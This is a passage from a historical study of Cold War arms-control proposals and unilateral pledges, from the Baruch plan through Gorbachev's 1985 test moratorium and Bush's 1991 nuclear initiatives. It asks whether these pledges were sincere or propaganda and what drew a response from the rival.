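The American plan of June 1946 fits this description. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up in stages once the controls were working. Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment. The Soviet Union was heavily outnumbered at the United Nations and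 relied on its veto. Dean Acheson, the State Department official who had overseen the report Baruch's plan was based on, thought the punishment clause would almost certainly lead the Soviets to reject the plan.

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko replied with a draft convention that put disarmament before inspection, reversing Baruch's order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and enforcement would rest mainly on each state's own laws. The United States would therefore have given up its monopoly before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, which it was secretly doing.

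Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, went further in September 1959, when he proposed to the UN General Assembly that all states disarm completely within four years. States would first cut their conventional forces, then disband their remaining troops and close all foreign bases, and destroy their nuclear weapons only in the last stage. The United States would therefore have had to leave its bases in Western Europe while the Soviet Union still had nuclear missiles. Moscow was willing to let inspectors watch weapons being destroyed but not count those that a state had kept. In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on principles for general disarmament, but not on whether inspectors could count the remaining weapons.

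A joker, a clause that the other side will not accept, is easier to recognise by its effect than by its purpose. Baruch believed that a ban without punishment would be worthless, and a Soviet government surrounded by American bases had reasons to want them closed. The same clause can be both a pretext for refusal and the minimum that its author could accept. A government that proposes a plan with a joker may still want some restraint. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 1.2 million men without waiting for a treaty, although he suspended the cuts in 1961 during the Berlin crisis.

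The two countries' unequal strength also made one-sided proposals likely. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* notes that Russia, which usually lagged in military technology, often called for bans on weapons it did not yet have. The United States, which usually led, tended to favour freezing the existing balance. Each could sincerely want the restraint it proposed while being confident that the other would object.

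### Eisenhower's calculations

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the atomic powers contribute nuclear material to an international agency for peaceful use, a plan he called Atoms for Peace. That month he wrote in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. The Soviet Union did not accept the idea of slowing the arms race in this way, but it took part in a large scientific conference in Geneva in 1955, and the agency was established in 1957. The diary entry shows that Eisenhower expected his country to gain if the Soviet Union agreed, which is different from hoping that it would refuse.

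Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of July 1955 offered the United States an advantage whether or not the Soviet Union accepted it. The two countries would exchange complete plans of their military installations and allow each other to photograph them from the air. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, traces the idea to a panel of eleven specialists who met for six days in June at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia. They were asked to explore ways of "exploiting Communist bloc vulnerabilities" before a summit in Geneva with the Soviet, British and French leaders.

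At breakfast the day before his speech, Eisenhower told the British that the Russians already knew where American installations were, so the United States would lose nothing. At lunch he asked his wartime comrade Marshal Georgy Zhukov, now the Soviet defence minister, about inspecting large installations such as airfields. Zhukov agreed in principle, but Eisenhower had not mentioned aircraft. McDonnell thinks Eisenhower was probably manoeuvring the Soviets into rejecting something they had seemed to favour.

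The next afternoon Eisenhower surprised the summit with the proposal. Within about an hour and a half, Khrushchev told him over a buffet dinner that it would only help the intelligence services. Soviet acceptance would have given the United States better information for choosing nuclear targets, while refusal made the Soviet Union look like an enemy of peace. McDonnell nevertheless judges the offer sincere, in the sense that Eisenhower would have honoured it and regarded Soviet acceptance as a triumph.

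Cheating would have been easy to detect, because a government that refused a flight plan would have revealed its cheating at once. The proposal still failed, because one side would have learned much more from the inspections than the other.

### A Soviet proposal that came too close

Eisenhower had asked for a new initiative partly to answer a Soviet one. For years the Soviet Union had demanded an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons before any controls or conventional cuts, much as Gromyko had in 1946. In September 1954 it dropped that demand and accepted a phased British and French plan as a basis for talks. On 10 May 1955 it accepted much of what the West had asked for on the size of armed forces and proposed control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields.

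Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, finds that the two sides were close to agreeing on the main terms of a treaty, but declassified American documents convinced him that the United States did not want one. In June 1955, for instance, Eisenhower approved the conclusion that a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests was against American interests except as part of a comprehensive disarmament agreement with safeguards. In September his negotiator placed a reservation on every substantive position the United States had taken before the Geneva summit.

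Evangelista describes this as a game of Deadlock rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides would rather disarm together than arm together, but each fears that the other will cheat. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers to keep arming even if the other really would disarm. Reassurance can reduce the fear of cheating, but it cannot change that preference. In the earlier arithmetic, a pledge could have raised Washington's belief in Soviet sincerity from 30% to 100% without changing US policy. This is a serious problem for supporters of GRIT, who tend to blame failure on mutual suspicion.

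Western suspicion was nevertheless real. In June 1955 the American magazine Commonweal conceded that the Soviet Union had made "considerable progress" towards a gradual plan with safeguards, but it called the Soviets devious and warned against any weakening of Western defences. American documents cannot show whether Moscow would have let control posts work as promised. Evangelista's sources on the Soviet side include Khrushchev's tape-recorded reminiscences and the memoir of a defector whose reliability others have questioned. His evidence is therefore much stronger on why the United States held back than on what the Soviet Union would have done.

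### The test halt of 1958

The Soviet Union announced its conditional halt to nuclear tests in March 1958, just after finishing a test series and shortly before an American one, HARDTACK I, was to begin. The Central Intelligence Agency had been expecting the move for months. Eisenhower complained to Khrushchev that Moscow was promising "in bold headlines" to stop while reserving the right to resume "in small type".

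The announcement still put Washington under pressure. On 30 April Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Eisenhower of a growing consensus that American insistence on testing was shielding the Soviet Union from pressure to accept good American proposals. Eisenhower went ahead with the HARDTACK I tests but had more added in case he decided to announce a pause afterwards. In August the Defense Department told him that political gains would have to outweigh the military disadvantage of a halt. His science adviser disagreed that a halt would be a disadvantage, arguing that it would preserve the American lead. Eisenhower decided in favour of a halt and said that opponents had overlooked "the question of world political position".

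A pledge aimed at world opinion helped bring about reciprocation, although American officials also saw technical benefits and some had been considering a ban before the Soviet announcement. McDonnell finds it puzzling that Moscow proposed a halt that would preserve the American lead. Good timing offered the Soviet Union only a short-term advantage, since it would eventually have to start another test series.

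Both countries hurried to test before the joint moratorium began. McDonnell counts 17 Soviet tests in September and October, so the original one-sided halt had lasted only about six months. The Soviet Union tested again on 1 and 3 November, after the agreed starting date, but Eisenhower chose to overlook them.

Data from the last American test series then undermined confidence in verification. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that monitors could reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not 5 as experts had thought. The United States wanted more inspections on Soviet soil than Moscow would allow. By February Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, was saying that Washington had originally wanted an agreement but no longer expected an acceptable one. He said that propaganda had "moved into the ascendency" and that the aim was now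 to avoid blame for the failure.

The agreed moratorium expired at the end of 1959, but the halt continued for another twenty months under separate declarations. Eisenhower held that the United States was free to test but would continue to abstain. The Soviet Union had said it would abstain as long as the United States and Britain did. Neither superpower had inspectors in the other's territory. Eisenhower had also secretly approved experiments with nuclear yields below one pound of TNT, which McDonnell thinks at least violated the spirit of the moratorium.

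In April 1961 American intelligence agencies judged secret Soviet tests unlikely, because Moscow probably feared the political damage of exposure. The theory of audience costs applies the same reasoning to a domestic audience. Even so, in May Robert Komer, on President John F. Kennedy's staff, argued that the main military case for resuming American tests was the growing risk of secret Soviet ones, rather than what the United States would gain from its own. Unverified restraint can become hard to sustain even when a government thinks the other side is probably complying.

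After a hostile summit with Khrushchev in June, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the test ban talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". In July his defence secretary recommended preparing to resume testing. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would test again and exploded a bomb on 1 September. The United States resumed testing on 15 September. The Soviet Union cited tests by France, which had never joined the halt, but neither of the countries named in the Soviet pledge had resumed. Both governments had been preparing to end the halt, but only the Soviet Union broke the terms of its pledge.

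### Brezhnev's promise and the war plans

Leonid Brezhnev's no-first-use pledge of June 1982 was even harder to check than a test halt. It also suited Soviet forces, because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had more troops and tanks in Europe than NATO, which relied partly on the threat of using nuclear weapons first. NATO would have given up more than the Soviet Union by making the same pledge.

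After the Cold War, East German and other Warsaw Pact archives revealed detailed preparations for a rapid offensive into Western Europe with large numbers of nuclear strikes. German officials who examined the East German papers concluded that planners had provided for early nuclear use, in some cases before NATO had used any nuclear weapons. In a 1979 Polish exercise, however, the Warsaw Pact launched its strikes after NATO had attacked.

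These records justify scepticism about the pledge, but they do not prove that the Soviet leadership meant to break it. Papers from before 1982 cannot show what the pledge changed. For that, historians would need to know whether Soviet commanders received different orders because of it. Officers also rehearse plans that political leaders may never authorise, and an army that expects an imminent nuclear attack may plan to pre-empt it while still thinking of itself as the defender. The plans are better evidence that NATO could not safely have relied on the pledge.

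### How historians judge motive

Internal papers are usually the best evidence of what a government expected, but officials write them to persuade colleagues. An official who privately praises a proposal's propaganda value may be trying to win over sceptics. Evangelista makes a similar point about Moscow, where supporters of arms control often had to argue that Soviet strength made an agreement possible. Some Western analysts took these arguments as proof that the Soviet Union felt strong, when it was well behind.

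The American archives are also fuller than the Soviet ones. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), which argues that states often use negotiations to pursue competitive aims, notes that few Soviet documents are available. Historians can therefore quote Eisenhower's calculations directly but must often infer Khrushchev's from his conduct. Even American records can take decades to appear. In 1982 officials refused to release much of a 1955 disarmament memorandum by the secretary of defence, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in 1989.

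Suspicious timing is easier to observe, but it shows only that a government tried to limit what it would lose by making a pledge, which honest and dishonest governments both have reason to do. The Soviet halt in March 1958 looks opportunistic because it came between a Soviet and an American test series, but a government that has just finished testing also loses the least by stopping. Eisenhower, too, wanted as much data as possible before his own pause, and that did not make his interest in a ban insincere.

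Historians also ask whether the rival received private notice, since a government that wants an agreement would normally prepare the other side. Eisenhower kept Open Skies secret from the Soviet delegation until he announced it, and Khrushchev's letter to him about the 1958 halt is dated four days after the public decree. But under Osgood's rules for GRIT, the initiator should announce steps publicly and keep them unpredictable, so a government sincerely following them could fail this test. Secrecy may also protect a proposal from opponents at home.

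A clause that the rival is sure to refuse suggests more strongly that a proposal was made for public opinion, unless the rival would have refused any proposal. In 1922 the Soviet government invited several of its neighbours to discuss proportional cuts in their armies. Potyarkin and Kortunov quote a protocol from the neighbours' preparatory meeting, which called any significant reductions that Russia might propose "unacceptable in advance". If their partisan collection quotes it fairly, the contents of the Soviet plan hardly mattered. Those countries had recently fought for or defended their independence from Russia, so their refusal does not necessarily show hostility to disarmament.

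Proposers can also be wrong about what the rival will accept. In late 1959 Eisenhower offered technical talks on detecting underground tests, assuming that Moscow would refuse, but it agreed. According to McDonnell, the Soviet scientists had instructions to ignore or dispute evidence that intrusive inspections were necessary, and the talks failed. Moscow's acceptance may therefore have been as tactical as Eisenhower's offer.

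### When the rival says yes

In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the planned deployment of 572 intermediate-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own, including the new SS-20. Many people called this "zero option" propaganda, because it required the Soviet Union to give up missiles already in place while the United States would only cancel missiles it had not yet deployed. Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, later wrote that it was absurd to expect the Soviet Union to agree.

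The Soviet Union did refuse, and it walked out of the talks when the American missiles began to arrive in 1983. Four years later Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the whole class of weapons, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty made that commitment legally binding. McDonnell calls the treaty the first agreement to dismantle an entire class of nuclear weapons.

A nuclear test ban had also been considered partly for its effect on public opinion before it became a treaty. In June 1961 Secretary of State Dean Rusk and his ambassador in Moscow discussed immediately proposing a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water, which would put the Soviet Union "in a position of turning down a reasonable proposal". Two years later both countries signed a treaty banning tests in those places and in outer space. The earlier idea of mutual overflights was also revived, in the Open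 Skies treaty signed in 1992.

In each case the rival eventually agreed to be bound, so these successes are weak evidence about restraint that no rival matches. They do show that governments can find it hard to abandon terms they proposed for propaganda. In 1987 some American and allied critics disliked the zero option once Gorbachev had accepted it, but their governments had defended it in public for six years. Public commitment did not always have this effect. In 1955, when the Soviet Union moved close to terms that Western governments had proposed, the United States withdrew its support for them.

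## Restraint carried out without a negotiated agreement: three cases from the archives

The restraints that American and Soviet leaders announced in 1969, 1985 and 1991 took effect without an agreement, unlike most of the proposals that governments made for public opinion. Bidgood and Revill compare these three cases, and enough records are now open to compare what each pledging state wanted with how its rival interpreted the pledge. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union responded by signing a treaty that it then secretly broke. In 1985 the Soviet Union halted nuclear tests, but the United States refused to do the same. Only the 1991 pledge brought a quick and similar response, when the United States withdrew most of its short-range nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did much the same.

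### Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium

On 29 July 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions from 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The text is in Safronchuk's *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*, which the Soviet mission circulated at the United Nations. The halt was to last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also stopped testing. The United States did not stop, but Gorbachev renewed the halt several times and kept to it until an American test in February 1987. By then the Soviet Union had gone 19 months without a test, while the United States had carried out more than 20.

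Gorbachev told an interviewer that September that he wanted "to break the vicious circle" in arms control. Talks on nuclear and space weapons had opened in Geneva in March and were making little progress. He had also replaced experienced foreign policy officials with people closer to his own views, so he could persist without an American response. Few Soviet documents on the origins of the decision are available, but a paper Soviet officials prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit describes how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons, which were part of President Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

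A mutual halt would also have disrupted Soviet plans less than American ones. The United States had been modernising its nuclear forces since 1981, with a new bomber, a new land-based missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. Soviet modernisation had begun earlier and was slowing down.

Reagan's officials thought the announcement was for show. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, used the phrase "grandstand call" in a memorandum to Reagan. An August draft of a reply to Gorbachev, in the Reagan Library's *1985 Correspondence* file, complains of an announcement "more appropriate to propaganda use than as a basis for serious negotiation". It is unclear whether Reagan ever sent the reply. The draft also says that the Soviet Union had apparently accelerated and completed its essential tests for 1985, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests". Many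 officials remembered how Moscow had ended the 1958–61 moratorium, and some also thought that it was breaking treaties it had already signed. A US briefing paper from that autumn, which the American history centre RRCHNM has put online, says that the Soviet Union had probably violated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a 1974 limit on the size of underground tests.

The way Gorbachev announced the halt made things worse. He wrote privately to Reagan on 28 July and went public the next day, which Jack Matlock, then the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, later called "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". Washington already knew of the idea of a moratorium, but it learned only on 28 July that the Soviet Union would stop alone. In April Moscow had offered to halt tests from 6 August, in response to a privately financed American group. The Los Angeles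 Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* described this as apparently part of an appeal to Western anti-nuclear activists. Gorbachev then privately proposed a joint moratorium in a letter of 10 June. Secretary of State George Shultz wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* that at first glance the letter contained nothing "particularly new".

Reagan countered by inviting Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. After Gorbachev's letter arrived, officials hurried to publicise the invitation as "a counter to the Soviet ploy", and the White House announced it just before Gorbachev's statement. At the United Nations in September 1984, Reagan had already proposed reciprocal visits to test sites. In *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev*, a memorandum of 18 July, Matlock (1985) mentions that the State Department already had instructions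 to prepare the invitation. Each side dismissed the other's proposal as a stunt. The Soviet news agency TASS called the American invitation a distraction, and Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in September that testing in front of observers "would be nothing else but the same arms race".

Gorbachev responded to American officials' objection that nobody could verify the halt. In November he departed from a prepared speech to urge a test ban that might include international verification, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). On 5 December he told Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome in the Soviet Union if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that this hint persuaded Reagan to reconsider his refusal to discuss a test ban. Reagan was willing to discuss how to verify limits on tests, but on 23 December he decided that the United States would have to keep testing for as long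 as it and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for their security.

This decision matters more than the quarrel over publicity. In August, Reagan had said that the United States would join a permanent ban once it could match the Soviet Union militarily, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. By December, his reason for testing no longer depended on what the Soviet Union did. As in the 1955 negotiations that Evangelista studied, better proof of Soviet sincerity would probably not have changed the American answer.

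American and Soviet experts met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss nuclear tests, and in September 1987 the two governments agreed to open full negotiations that December. Each side visited the other's test site in January 1988. Later that year, they measured nuclear explosions at each other's sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. In 1990 they ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, both from the 1970s.

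### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, including those designed to incapacitate rather than kill, and would confine its research to defence, such as immunisation. He asked the Defense Department how to dispose of existing stocks and supported the principles of a British draft treaty. He set no end date and attached no conditions, though he said he hoped other nations would follow.

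When Nixon gave up biological weapons, the US Army believed, after extensive trials on land and at sea, that it could mount a large-scale attack with them. But they added little to a huge nuclear arsenal. The president's science advisers described them as slow to act, unpredictable, unreliable in the field and quick to deteriorate in storage. A week before the announcement, the National Security Council concluded that their "military retaliatory value" was "not great". It recommended keeping chemical weapons, which it considered more useful as a deterrent.

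The United States also had a reason to discourage others, because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had more to lose than to gain from the spread of a cheap substitute. In 1964 the Central Intelligence Agency had warned that even many less developed countries would face few obstacles to acquiring some biological or chemical weapons. American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had also drawn criticism at the United Nations, and 5,000 scientists had signed a petition calling for a policy review. In private Nixon was dismissive of the treaty that followed, and he left the renunciation out of his memoirs.

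Bidgood and Revill found no sign that Washington had discussed the decision with Moscow beforehand. Afterwards, Washington made an unusual effort to show that it was keeping its word. In July 1971 it began destroying stocks and converting facilities, with wide press coverage. It also published more about its research, and the Soviet health minister accepted its invitation to visit a converted facility. In their history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers "unquestionably" had access to all this information.

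Nixon's 1969 pledge to give up biological weapons does not seem to have persuaded the Soviet military. Sergei Rogov, a senior figure at the Russian Academy of Sciences, said in a later interview that Soviet officers would not have believed the assurances "regardless of what the US did to 'prove it'". This was partly because of Cold War attitudes, but the evidence was also incomplete, since destroying a stockpile in public cannot show that no other weapons exist. The pledge also allowed defensive research, which involves many of the same organisms and techniques as offensive work. Some Russian scholars still contend that American research into biological weapons continued after 1969.

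The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons, but in August 1970 American diplomats noticed signs that it might accept a separate biological one. In March 1971 an American official described a new Soviet draft as a "substantial shift" towards the American position. On 5 August the two countries submitted identical texts, and in April 1972 states began to sign the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. The superpowers had considerably weakened the British draft, partly because they wanted to move on to nuclear negotiations they considered more important. The convention gave neither side a right to inspect the other.

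The Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme for decades, and it greatly expanded the programme after signing the convention. Much of the new work took place under the cover of Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that the government set up in the early 1970s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but had no way to settle the question. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

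It is hard to say how far the expansion was a response to the American pledge. Soviet commanders may have believed that the United States was cheating and thought that they were keeping up. They may instead have seen a chance to gain an advantage in a field that their rival had abandoned. Or they may have wanted to exploit advances in genetics whatever the United States did, since their programme was much older than Nixon's announcement. Rogov's account supports the first explanation, but it comes from a civilian scholar speaking years later. Better proof of American restraint might in principle have helped if the problem was disbelief, but it would have made cheating more attractive to officials looking for an advantage.

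The United States lost little militarily by giving up the weapons unilaterally, because it had never relied on them. But the pledge did not achieve its broader purpose of keeping such weapons out of other arsenals, at least in the Soviet Union. Nixon's announcement probably helped produce a treaty, so it looks like a success if judged only by signatures.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

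On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield) and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He also took strategic bombers off alert, along with missiles due for elimination under the new START treaty, and cancelled several weapons programmes. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, put the total at more than 3,000 warheads to dismantle and more than 1,000 to store. Bush suggested matching steps to the Soviet Union but said he would act whether or not it took them.

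Bush was worried mainly about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners had detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within days, but it left Washington unsure whether Moscow could keep track of thousands of small, widely scattered warheads. A negotiated treaty would have taken too long. Bush also faced a growing budget deficit, and the US Navy was already interested in taking some nuclear weapons off its ships. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the military's proposal went further than the one Bush announced. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were prepared to eliminate every tactical nuclear weapon at sea, but civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on keeping many cruise missile warheads in storage.

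Gorbachev replied on 5 October, eight days later. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, to take tactical weapons off ships, and to remove 503 long-range missiles from alert. He also promised a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Bunn and Holloway estimate that his promises covered more than 10,000 warheads. Bush announced further cuts in January 1992, and Yeltsin, who now led an independent Russia, announced his own the next day.

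Even in this friendlier period, many senior Soviet officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, according to the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev. Gorbachev had to persuade them, and the state of the economy may have helped, since one official estimated that the Soviet measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Soviet leaders also worried about losing control of their weapons. The Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition coalition, had already tried to seize some. The army was withdrawing tactical weapons from most of the outlying republics before Bush spoke, so his announcement cannot have caused all of the Soviet restraint that followed.

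The two governments had not agreed on inspections, data exchange or common definitions. This was partly an American choice, since Gorbachev had proposed negotiating a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons and the United States was not ready to do so. Both sides had promised to put the withdrawn warheads in "central storage", but they soon found that they disagreed about what the term meant. The Americans meant a place far from the bases where the ships, aircraft and missiles were, while the Russians meant any store run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, even one at a naval base.

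The size of the cuts was also unclear. In 2004 Russia announced that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75%, but it never said from what total. One authoritative but unofficial estimate is that the Soviet Union had 22,000 in 1991, in which case the cut would have left 5,500, but a starting total of 15,000 would have left 3,750. Independent estimates for the early 2000s put the number ready for use at about 2,000, while the total also included retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. Russia and NATO began exchanging figures on their percentage cuts in 1997 but stopped after the 1999 war in Kosovo.

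*Lopsided Arms Control* (Gottemoeller, 2000), a newspaper article by a former American official, describes her conversation with a Russian naval officer. He told her that the navy had taken its warheads ashore but still judged captains by how well their crews could handle nuclear weapons. She said that the United States had dropped such training, but he did not believe her because no treaty had required it, even after she explained that the reason was money. This is one anecdote about an unnamed man, but it shows how two countries can both carry out a pledge and still misjudge what the other has done.

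Late in 2004 Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives and described them as a "goodwill" gesture, but Sokov and Potter think that it probably completed the reductions two or three years later. In 2018 the Russian foreign ministry said that the initiatives remained "fully relevant". The United States had finished in 2003, five years behind its own schedule, apparently because it was short of money and of capacity to take warheads apart. Sokov and Potter credit the initiatives with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty had achieved. This figure is also an estimate, because the two sides had not agreed on a baseline.

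### What differed between the cases

| | Test moratorium, 1985 | Biological weapons, 1969 | Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rival's programme | In the middle of modernising | Active and soon to expand | Modernisation complete |
| What the pledger gave up | Tests, for a few months at a time | Stocks and production, but not defensive research | Thousands of warheads, some of which it kept in storage |
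| Private notice to the rival | One day, after a joint halt was proposed in June | None on record | A few hours, with a briefing and a telephone call |
| Relations | Hostile but starting to improve | Hostile, before détente | Close |
| Rival's response | Kept testing and offered a site visit | Signed a treaty and secretly broke it | Matched most of the steps |

The cases give only weak support for Bidgood and Revill's advice to approach the rival privately first. Gorbachev gave Reagan a day's notice in 1985, and Bush gave Gorbachev less. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev on the morning of 27 September 1991, Bush telephoned him later that day, and the television broadcast followed that evening. Unlike Gorbachev's notice to Reagan, Bush's call was a conversation in which Gorbachev could ask questions, and the two men had known each other since 1985. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that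 they cannot separate the effect of this personal approach from the effects of good relations and the size of the American cuts.

How much a state sacrificed does not explain the results well either. If hard-to-reverse sacrifices were the most persuasive, the destruction of biological weapons should have had more effect than it did. The rival matched the withdrawals of 1991, even though they were at first fairly easy to undo. Bunn and Holloway point out that Bush could have sent the weapons back if he had received no satisfactory response. A test moratorium is also easy to end, but Gorbachev gave up more each time he renewed his while the United States went on testing.

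The state of the rival's weapons programme fits the outcomes better. The United States needed tests for new weapons in 1985 and refused to stop them. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union was about to expand its biological programme, and did so despite the treaty. By 1991 both countries had finished their nuclear build-ups, and the Gulf War had just shown how much the United States could do with precise conventional weapons. In these cases, rivals gave up what they had little further use for. Bidgood and Revill put more weight on whether the two sides are at similar stages, but when nobody has yet matched a pledge, the rival's own plans are probably more useful to look at.

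Bidgood and Revill suggest that a fair amount of trust must already exist for a rival to read a unilateral signal correctly. But supporters of GRIT recommend unilateral steps to create trust where there is none. If both are right, a single pledge is least likely to convince a rival when the parties most need it, and only a long series of steps has much chance of doing so.

### Whether the unreciprocated moratorium worked

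The 1985 moratorium failed in its stated aim, since the United States never joined it. Several scholars nevertheless think it helped over time. Alan Collins argues that Gorbachev's persistence began to reduce Western suspicion. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman find that the moratorium improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, American allies and a few of Reagan's officials. Bidgood and Revill add that it helped revive talks on testing, which prepared the way for the Joint Verification Experiment and the ratifications of 1990.

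There is something to be said for this. If the Soviet Union had merely finished its tests for 1985, as Reagan thought, it could easily have kept a promise that ran only to the end of that year. A purely opportunistic government would then have had good reason to resume, especially since the United States had not met the condition for continuing. Instead Gorbachev waited another 13 months or so. The later renewals were therefore much better evidence of his intentions than the original announcement. (They were still compatible with a wish to obstruct SDI.)

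American officials did not necessarily read them that way. When Gorbachev extended the halt in August 1986, US government analysts of foreign media judged in FBIS Trends (1986) that his speech "seemed designed primarily" to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. The analysts may have been right about the audience even if Gorbachev was sincere. On this evidence, Collins's claim about suspicion is harder to confirm in official papers than the claim about public opinion.

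The link to the later agreements is weaker still. The two treaties ratified in 1990 limited the size of nuclear explosions but allowed testing to continue. Reagan had been asking for better ways to verify them since before the moratorium, and the site visits of 1988 resembled the exchange he had proposed in 1984. The outcome was therefore closer to the American agenda than to the Soviet one, and most of it came after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. Over the same years, the two countries' leaders had held several summits and signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Moscow had also become far more willing to accept inspectors, and in 1986 it let private American scientists install seismic stations near its main test site. Any of these developments could have led to the Joint Verification Experiment without a 19-month halt.

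A different moratorium is a better case for a slow effect. Gorbachev's reply to Bush in October 1991 included a one-year halt to tests, which Yeltsin later extended. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, credits this halt with prompting a bipartisan bill in the US Congress. The resulting law of October 1992 suspended American tests and, according to Bunn and Holloway, allowed only a limited number afterwards, for safety and reliability. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then declined to pay for those, and President Bill Clinton continued the suspension. A Soviet promise much like the one that had failed in 1985 thus drew a matching step within a year. By then, however, the Cold War had ended and the United States had far less need for new warheads.

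Congress had done something similar before. Reagan refused to match the Soviet ban on anti-satellite weapons that Andropov announced in 1983, but in 1986 Congress cut off money for a year for American tests against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union did not test either. It renewed the restriction in one form or another until 1995. A legislature may therefore reciprocate a pledge that the executive has rejected. Soviet pledges aimed at Washington could succeed this way, but Moscow had no comparable body that could have forced the Soviet military to follow Nixon's example.

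### What three cases cannot prove

Bidgood and Revill draw eight lessons from the three cases, but with so few cases, several explanations fit equally well. In 1991 relations were better than in 1985, the leaders knew each other, both countries had finished modernising, the cuts were larger and the Soviet economy was in crisis. Any of these might account for the quicker response. Separating their effects would require comparing pledges that differed in only one respect, and such pledges are rare.

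The cases also influenced one another. Memories of 1961 shaped the American response to Gorbachev's moratorium, as did suspicions that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which had followed Nixon's pledge. In the American briefing paper of autumn 1985, the convention appears among the agreements that Moscow had allegedly broken. By 1991 Bush could judge Gorbachev by six years of conduct, including the moratorium. If the disappointment of 1985 partly led to the success of 1991, the two outcomes are not independent.

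All three pledgers were superpowers that could withstand a mistake, and they gave up weapons that they could largely replace with others. Nixon kept his nuclear and chemical arsenals, and Bush kept thousands of strategic warheads. A weaker state, or one that gave up its main means of defence, would run a different risk. The cases are also famous partly because they had results, and researchers are less likely to study pledges that a rival ignored.

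Bunn and Holloway's history offers a partial check because it covers more attempts, including failures. Between 1953 and 1961, Nikita Khrushchev cut Soviet forces by more than two million men, but the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda and said economic conditions had forced him to make them. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops, including withdrawals from Eastern Europe larger than anything NATO had asked for in 14 years of talks. NATO responded by offering to discuss limits on aircraft, which it had previously refused to do, and by giving up a planned short-range nuclear missile. Soviet military leaders complained that this was not enough, and many who shared their view supported the coup of August 1991. Hardliners may therefore punish their own leader for restraint that the rival only partly reciprocates.

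Across this longer list, Bunn and Holloway find that most of the successful measures were conditional ones, in which the initiator specified what the rival should do in return. Most of these followed private talks. Gorbachev's troop cuts and Bush's withdrawals were the main exceptions, and Bunn and Holloway rank the long-term results of the troop cuts above those of any other measure they considered. The success of conditional measures is only limited evidence that unilateral pledges work, because a conditional step that both sides have discussed in private is close to an informal bargain. Counting successes also favours conditional offers. If a rival turns one down, the initiator usually does nothing, so there is no restraint to study, whereas an unconditional pledge that the rival ignores counts as a failure.

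## Governments' weapons pledges now in force or recently ended

Historians can compare the pledges of 1969, 1985 and 1991 with at least some of the internal papers behind them. Governments keep most of those papers closed when a pledge is still in force or ended only recently. Outsiders therefore have to judge whether the pledge restrained the government by looking at what it could have done without the pledge, what it stood to gain, and, if the pledge has ended, how it behaved afterwards.

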